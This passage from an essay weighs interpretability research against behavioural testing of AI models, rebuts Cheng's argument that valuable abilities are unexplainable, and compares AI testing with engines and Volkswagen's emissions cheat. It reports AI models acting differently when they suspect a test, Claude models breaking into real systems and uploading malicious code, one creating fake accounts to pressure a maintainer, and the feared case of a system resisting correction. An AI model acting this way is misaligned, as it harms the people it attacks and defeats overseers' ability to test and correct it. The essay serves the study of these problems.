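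The comparison with weather has a weakness too. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because their random motions average out. Training adjusts a network's weights together, so the details may not cancel out. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that many details don't matter most of the time. But by their own argument about size, a summary in terms of honesty must also leave out unusual cases, because it is shorter than a map of circuits.

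Other writers reject the idea that networks are too complex to explain. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, often meets sceptics who think that the best models are bound to be uninterpretable, and he answers them in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. They require an explanation to concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, describe causes step by step, and be open to refutation. The BERT neuron shows why the last requirement matters, since a second set of sentences was enough to expose the mistake. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) had already argued that making AI safe requires the functional understanding that mechanistic research aims for. These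 arguments don't show that anyone can explain a whole leading model, but they are a reason not to give up on partial explanations, which are all that engineers have had for most machines.

### More modest aims

Many researchers who do this work have since lowered their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. They now pick problems that matter for safety and measure progress on tasks with a clear result. If a simple method detects harmful requests better than an elaborate one, they can use it.

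Nanda's talk explaining the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, began with a case from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Good results might therefore have shown only that it behaved well when it detected a test. Researchers found internal patterns associated with artificial situations, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. The model misbehaved more in some of them. The researchers had learned something they could not have learned from the model's ordinary answers, without having explained the whole model.

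Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that over the past year the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the need to find out why models have done things their makers did not want, including attacking real computer systems.

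Some newer tools are designed to read intermediate steps that a model does not write down. The *Jacobian lens* uses a table, averaged over many texts, of how much each of the model's outputs would change if each number in a middle layer changed slightly. The table translates the layer's activity into the words that activity makes more likely. For the question about Dallas, a good lens would show "Texas" partway through, though the model writes only "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar patterns of activity and discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests it picked up such intermediate steps more reliably, but they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

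### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

If a recent argument is right, even the more modest programme will always miss what matters most. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a large language model (LLM).
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
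3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an *expert system*, a kind of program popular in the 1980s, which applied IF-THEN rules that programmers wrote after interviewing experts.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly those that no such rules can capture.

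The argument has a gap between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 counts any complete set of readable rules as an expert system, but the evidence for step 4 concerns only systems that people built from interviews. The failure of those systems shows that experts could not state all they knew. It doesn't show how capable rules extracted from a working model would be. Rules that described the model's behaviour on every input would be exactly as capable as the model.

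Much depends on what "human-readable" means. A language model runs on a digital computer, so for inputs of limited length its behaviour is a finite list of cases. With 50,000 possible tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, the list would have about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ entries. Such a list is logically possible but too long for anyone to write or read. A more defensible claim is that no *short* set of rules describes a model exactly. Cheng cites a similar theorem, that any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs, and says his own conclusion is stronger.

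Even if step 5 were sound, the conclusion would not follow from it. If rules cannot cover everything a model does, then something lies outside them, but it need not be everything of value. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network adds numbers that wrap round at 113, as hours on a clock wrap round at 12. It turns the numbers a and b into sines and cosines and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

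cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network had learned this from examples, and it added just as well after they had explained it.

Cheng also argues that rules fail because the quantities in a skill or a network all depend on one another continuously, while language and mathematics are discrete. But Whipple's equations describe in one line how a bicycle's lean and steering continuously affect each other. Cheng then uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to deny that models could explain themselves. The theorem shows that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, not that a system cannot describe itself. Researchers can check a model's explanation of itself by changing the part it mentions and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

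Cheng still values interpretability for narrowing the most dangerous blind spots, but recommends controlling what a model can do, through permissions and physical barriers, instead of relying on its good character. This advice is sensible even if the paper's argument fails, because nobody understands these models well today.

### Testing without the mechanism

For now, developers judge a model mainly by its behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training on cases like those in a test raised scores on that test but did not improve the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut the model's misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories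 about AIs behaving well, also helped.

Thompson's circuit was similarly unreliable outside the temperatures at which it evolved. But Kutasov and colleagues discovered their problem by running more behavioural tests. A developer who keeps some tests out of training can find out whether an improvement is real without looking inside the model.

Behaviour is harder to interpret when it depends on what a model takes its situation to be. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their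 surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, which it called misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment.

Observers could not tell from the break-ins alone whether the models would have done the same to a target they believed was real. The UK AI Security Institute tested this after a separate incident in July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The experiment produced this useful result without examining the model's inner workings. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is not clear how much of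 the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

### How far the comparison with engines holds

In some ways, trial and error suits AI better than it suited steam engines. Developers can run a model millions of times, restore it to its earlier state after every trial, and record everything it does. Many failures are obvious within seconds, for instance when a program doesn't run or a proof checker rejects a step. If a proof passes the checker, people can rely on it without knowing how the network found it.

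Rare failures are harder to rule out. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably consistent with the result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n. After 10,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses.

That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose that a model misbehaves 2 per cent of the time when it takes a situation to be real and never when it takes it to be a test, and that it judges correctly 95 per cent of the time. Testers will see it misbehave in

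0.05 × 2% = 0.1%

of trials, while users will meet

0.95 × 2% = 1.9%

which is 19 times as much. More trials of the same kind would only measure the wrong number more precisely.

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and reduced pollution until the test was over. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring emissions while driving on ordinary roads, so testers can catch such a machine from its behaviour if the test is enough like normal use. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, and investigators later found it in the code. A language model could learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and there would be no line of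 code to find. The best available substitute for inspecting code may be work like the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which directly changed the model's internal signs of a test.

Engineers were also able to learn from engine failures because the damage was limited. A boiler explosion could kill everyone near it, but other boats kept running and other engineers could examine the wreck. A fault in a widely used AI model would be present in every copy, like the suspect software in thousands of Airbus aircraft. Yudkowsky and others fear a worse case, in which a system more capable than its makers resists correction and leaves them no chance to try again. We can't estimate from past machines how likely that is. Ngo suggested in 2021 that someone with Yudkowsky's outlook in the 1930s would have called the actual history of nuclear weapons "insanely optimistic", and Yudkowsky agreed that it had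 gone surprisingly well. But governments could see what a nuclear weapon did, whereas an AI system might behave differently when it is being watched.

If developers might not be able to recover from a failure, they need protection that doesn't depend on having seen it first. Cheng's barriers are one kind, but in the incidents Anthropic assessed, the barrier was a network setting that someone had misconfigured. Still, engineers understand network settings well enough to check every part of one before a test begins, which nobody can yet do for a model.
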